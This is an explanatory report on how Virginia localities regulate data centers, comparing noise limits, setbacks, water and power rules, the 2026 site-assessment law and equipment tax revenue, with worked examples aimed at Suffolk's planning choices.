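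In April 2026, York's planning commission backed adding a 65 dBC cap to limit low-frequency noise as well, according to Citizen Portal's *Planning commission advances updated data‑center rules* (2026). At night, this cap would be about 5 decibels higher than the one in Prince William's 2025 draft. It is unclear whether York's supervisors adopted it.

The Franklin News-Post described a proposal that is stricter in another way. It would limit data centers to 50 dBA and prohibit any clearly audible pure tone, such as a hum or whine, at the edge of residential land. An outside engineer would have to model the noise under the worst conditions, with cooling at its peak and generators being tested. This is better than modeling an average day, because if the cooling proves too loud in the first hot summer, the locality can hardly ask the company to redesign it.

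### Setbacks, buffers and districts

The distances in Virginia codes vary widely.

| Locality | Status | Distances |
|---|---|---|
| Fairfax County | Adopted September 2024 | Buildings 200 feet from residential lot lines; equipment 300 feet, unless the building stands in between |
| York County | Proposed text, 2025 | 200 feet from all property lines and 500 feet from any home |
| James City County | Policy, November 2025 | 1,000 feet from occupied homes; 250 feet from historic, recreational and environmentally sensitive areas |
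| Henry County | Approved 2026 | Front setback of at least 100 feet |

Distance also achieves much of what a noise rule would. Over open ground, sound from a compact source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. If equipment 200 feet from the property line just met York's 55 dBA limit there, a house 500 feet from the equipment would get about 47 dBA. At James City's 1,000 feet, it would get about 41, slightly less than the night level that Prince William's consultant recommended. Sound from a long row of fans fades more slowly, so actual levels would be somewhat higher.

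Large separation distances take up a lot of land. A circle with a 500-foot radius around one house covers 18 acres, and one with a 1,000-foot radius covers 72. In rural Suffolk, a few scattered farmhouses could rule out most of a large site. Residents may want that. In Chesapeake, Linda Tindell told the city council to require a three-mile separation so that the city would have "zero suitable sites", WMRA reported. A city that wants some data centers has to check its distances against a map before it adopts them.

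Buffers are mostly for appearance. York's draft requires 50 feet of evergreens on every side, and James City asks for 100 feet along public roads. The Prince William County Planning Commission's *Zoning Text Amendment to the Data Center Opportunity Zone Overlay District* sets standards for an earth bank at least six feet high, planted with trees and shrubs, and for 10-foot solid fences between substations and homes. James City expects its evergreens to reduce noise too, but trees do little to stop a low-pitched hum.

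Height affects how far people can see a building. York's 2025 text limits buildings to 35 feet unless the supervisors approve more, and the 2026 update would raise the limit to 75 feet, which is usual in the county's industrial districts. A resident, Elizabeth Wilkins, objected that doubling the height invited double the servers, energy use and noise. Her concern is fair if the rules limit only the building's size, but a noise limit at the property line would apply however many floors the building had.

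Most localities start by choosing which districts will allow data centers. James City permits them only in its general industrial district, with a special use permit. The Daily Signal reported that Chesapeake's planning commission also recommended industrial districts only. Henry County, in southern Virginia, went further and created a separate data center district. A developer there needs a rezoning and a special use permit but does not have to buy the land first, because a purchase contract that depends on the approvals is enough, according to Cardinal News' *Stricter data center regulations approved in Henry County* (2026).

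The objection to allowing data centers only on industrial land is that the people nearby already live with industry. In James City County, most industrial land is in the south, near the Grove community. BASF, a chemical company, owns the site of a former fiber plant there and called it "uniquely suited" to a data center. Nearly 100 residents signed a petition against one, according to WHRO's *James City County is the latest Virginia county to regulate data centers*. Robin Wootton, who started the petition, said the community had lived with "over-industrialization" for decades and wanted the land for river access.

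Suffolk's plan to choose parts of districts could avoid some of this. The planners could leave out industrial parcels that border homes, which a rule for a whole district would include. They would have to justify each line they drew, and owners just outside the chosen areas would probably complain.

Suffolk also has to decide how binding its numerical limits should be. York's are in the zoning text, while James City's are in a policy that guides the supervisors when they consider a permit but mostly uses the word "should". A policy is quicker to write and easier to adapt to an unusual site. James City adopted its policy 64 days after it changed its zoning code, and Ruth Larson, a supervisor, thought the policy should probably have come first. But a council can ignore its own policy when a developer offers enough money, so the most important limits, such as those on noise at night, are safer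 in the zoning text.

### Rules by size

Wyne's suggestion that Suffolk might treat data centers differently depending on their resource needs has some precedent. Fairfax limits the size of by-right data centers in most districts and requires the supervisors' approval for larger ones. Neighboring Norfolk is considering a similar rule, according to WHRO's *Norfolk considers requiring council approval for large data centers* (2026). James City's draft policy capped data centers at 80,000 square feet, but the adopted version has no size limit.

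Suffolk could use a project's power and water demand to decide whether it needs the council's approval. A small server building with ordinary air conditioning could be allowed by right in an industrial district, while a project that needs its own substation would go to the council. The threshold would have to cover all of a project's planned phases.

York's text also covers what happens when a data center closes. If it stops operating for 30 days, the owner has a week to explain why and submit a plan to restart. If it won't reopen, the county can order the equipment removed within 180 days. Before getting a building permit, the owner has to sign an agreement that lets the county remove the equipment at the owner's cost. James City instead asks for buildings that someone else could reuse. A large windowless building with heavy electrical equipment has few other uses, so Suffolk might want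 both rules.

### Water

Many data centers cool their servers by evaporating water. The water goes into the air instead of the sewer, so the operator must keep replacing it. Their water use peaks in hot weather, when residents are watering their lawns and the water system has the least spare capacity.

Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, used about 355 million gallons of water in 2021, or nearly a million gallons a day. That is more than 50 times the 18,000 gallons a day reported for one Prince William data center.

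The larger figure is unusual for Virginia. The Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the General Assembly's research agency, studied the industry in 2024 and found that most data centers used about as much water as a large office building, or less. A few used substantially more, so Suffolk needs a rule that covers those exceptions.

York's draft requires a letter from the water supplier confirming that it has enough capacity, and it prohibits wells. James City has similar standards and also asks for closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same liquid. Developers there should agree on when they will drain, flush and refill the system, because that can take a lot of water at once. In August, Chesapeake's council prohibited data centers from using groundwater, according to WTKR's *Chesapeake city council unanimously approves data center zoning ordinance*.

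Suffolk should write its water and noise standards together. A data center with closed-loop cooling does not evaporate water, so it usually needs more fans or chillers to get rid of the heat, and those use electricity and make noise. Strict limits on both water use and noise would require expensive equipment, though developers may well be able to afford it.

Suffolk has more control over water than over electricity because it runs its own water utility. It can tell an applicant how much it can supply, and it could set a daily maximum as a permit condition. Chesapeake residents asked for regular reports on water use, which would let a city check such a condition. In eastern Virginia, anyone who pumps 300,000 gallons or more a month from wells needs a state permit, so a data center that pumped 18,000 gallons a day, or about 540,000 a month, would need one.

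### Electricity

A data center's demand for electricity is large and constant. At full load, a 30-megawatt data center would use about as much electricity as 24,000 homes. The utility may have to build a transmission line as well as a substation to supply it.

In a 2024 study, JLARC estimated that Virginia's demand for electricity would double within ten years if nothing limited data center growth. Building enough power plants and lines to supply the centers could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical Dominion household's bill by 2040, before inflation. Part of the increase would come from the cost of a larger system, which all customers share.

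Local rules deal mainly with whether power is available and where the lines go. York's draft requires a letter from the electric utility about nearby substations and transmission lines. Its 2026 update would require more detail, including projected use in each phase, and new confirmation every five years. County staff explained that operators replace their equipment every three to five years, so a building's power demand can grow without construction that neighbors would notice.

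James City wants data centers within two miles of an existing transmission line, with new lines underground. Prince William similarly put its data center zone near lines of at least 115 kilovolts. Building near existing lines reduces the need for new ones but doesn't eliminate it, because an existing line may already be at capacity.

A utility's letter offers limited protection because it shows that the utility can serve the project, perhaps after years of construction, but does not commit the utility to a route or a price. The analysis that the Franklin News-Post describes is more useful because the applicant would also have to identify the upgrades its project requires. The council could then ask the utility, before voting, where those upgrades would go.

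Suffolk can decide some of the questions that residents raise about data centers but not others:

| Question | Who decides | What Suffolk can do |
|---|---|---|
| Where data centers go, and how close to homes | The city | Write the rules and vote on permits |
| Noise | The city | Set limits and enforce them |
| Public water supply | The city's utility | Set conditions and charges for service |
| Electricity rates | The State Corporation Commission, which regulates utilities | Comment in rate cases |
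| Major transmission lines | The State Corporation Commission | Comment on the route |
| Air pollution from generators | Mainly state environmental regulators | Limit testing hours and location |
| Exemption from sales tax | The General Assembly | Lobby |

The rules on rates have changed since JLARC's study. In November 2025 the State Corporation Commission approved a new Dominion rate class, starting in 2027, for customers that need 25 megawatts or more. These customers will have to sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and 60% of the generation capacity, even if they use less. This should protect other customers if a data center company cancels or shrinks a project after the utility has built for it. It does less to limit the general rise in costs when demand grows faster than supply.

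### The 2026 law on site studies

Virginia localities can require of developers only what the state authorizes. In 2024, JLARC recommended that the legislature expressly let localities require sound studies and water use estimates before they approve a data center. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed a bill on site assessments in 2025. The legislature passed a new one in 2026, after he left office, and it took effect in July.

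Accounts of the new law differ. Compute Law Blog's *Virginia zoning and land use for AI data centers* says it requires site assessments for "high energy use facilities", including the effect of their noise on homes and schools within 500 feet. WHRO reported in May that it would let cities require the analysis of utility needs that Wyne wanted. Both may be right, since the new law may be structured like the bill that Youngkin vetoed, which required the noise study and let localities add other subjects, such as water and farmland.

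York and James City were already asking for sound studies and evidence of water capacity in permit applications before the law took effect. The law may help Suffolk mainly by making it harder for a developer to argue that the city has no power to ask for that information.

The 500-foot distance is too short for a large project. Sound drops 6 decibels with each doubling of distance, so a house 1,000 feet away gets only 6 decibels less than one at 500 feet, and the lowest frequencies of the hum fade less than the rest. Suffolk could require a wider study in its own rules if the law allows it. The city will also need limits to judge the study against, because the law's assessment only provides information.

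### Tax revenue

Virginia localities tax a data center's land and building as real estate, and its servers and other equipment as business personal property. The equipment is often worth more than the building. State law lets a locality set a separate rate for data center equipment, so Suffolk could tax data centers more heavily without raising the rate for other businesses.

Localities usually tax only a share of what the equipment originally cost, and the share often falls each year. Take a 30-megawatt data center with land and a building worth $200 million and equipment that cost $300 million. Suppose the tax rates are $1 per $100 of value for real estate and $4 per $100 for equipment, which are round numbers for illustration and not Suffolk's actual rates. If the taxable share of the equipment's cost starts at 50% and falls by ten points a year, the city collects:

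| Year | Tax on equipment | Tax on real estate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.0 million | $2.0 million | $8.0 million |
| 2 | $4.8 million | $2.0 million | $6.8 million |
| 3 | $3.6 million | $2.0 million | $5.6 million |
| 4 | $2.4 million | $2.0 million | $4.4 million |
| 5 | $1.2 million | $2.0 million | $3.2 million |

Revenue over the five years totals $28 million, falling from about $85 per Suffolk resident in the first year to about $34 in the fifth. Each extra dollar on the equipment rate adds $1.5 million in the first year. A flat taxable share of 20% would instead bring in $4.4 million every year, which is easier to budget for.

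The estimate depends heavily on the equipment. Expensive AI chips could triple the equipment's value and bring in $18 million in taxes from equipment alone in the first year. Revenue also rises when the operator replaces its servers and falls between replacements. If the council used the first year's revenue to fund permanent programs, it could face a shortfall by the fourth year.

Other localities have had to decide whether the revenue is worth it. Kiser (2026) reported in *No Byte Tonight* that Fredericksburg's council voted 7-0 in August against rezoning land for two data center buildings along Interstate 95, despite a projected $23.4 million in taxes. It is unclear how many years the projection covered. In James City, Supervisor Michael Hipple wanted more time before the county restricted data centers because he did not want to "lock out an opportunity for our revenue". BASF's representative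 made the same argument, citing a planned county government center estimated to cost $250 million.

How a locality spends data center revenue also affects how easily it can adjust if that revenue falls. Henrico can scale back its payments to its housing fund, which have reached tens of millions of dollars. Prince William would find it much harder to reverse its school funding and property tax relief. Loudoun has commitments of both kinds, including lower property taxes and a $16 million crisis center that it built in two years, according to News From The States.

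JLARC found in 2024 that data centers provided as much as 31% of local revenue in the Virginia localities with established industries. Supervisor Juli Briskman's worry about Loudoun's dependence makes sense at that level. The county would have to replace a large part of its budget if companies slowed their server purchases, and it may also find it harder to refuse the next project. Suffolk is far less dependent on data centers, and it could stay that way by spending the equipment tax mainly on one-time projects from the start.

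Virginia separately exempts qualifying data centers from sales tax on their equipment. As of 2024, an operator generally had to invest at least $150 million and create 50 jobs to qualify. JLARC estimated that the exemption saved companies $928 million in fiscal year 2023. At the 6% sales tax rate in Hampton Roads, the exemption would save the data center in the example $18 million on its first set of servers, including $3 million in local sales tax.

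This year's budget dispute was over that exemption. On 18 June, less than two weeks before the new fiscal year and with some people worried about a government shutdown, lawmakers said they would present a compromise the next day, according to WHRO. It is unclear how the compromise affected the exemption. If the state eventually reduces or ends the exemption, Virginia will become less attractive to developers choosing between states, and Suffolk may get fewer applications than its planners expect. The city would collect some sales tax, as well as property taxes, from the projects that still came.
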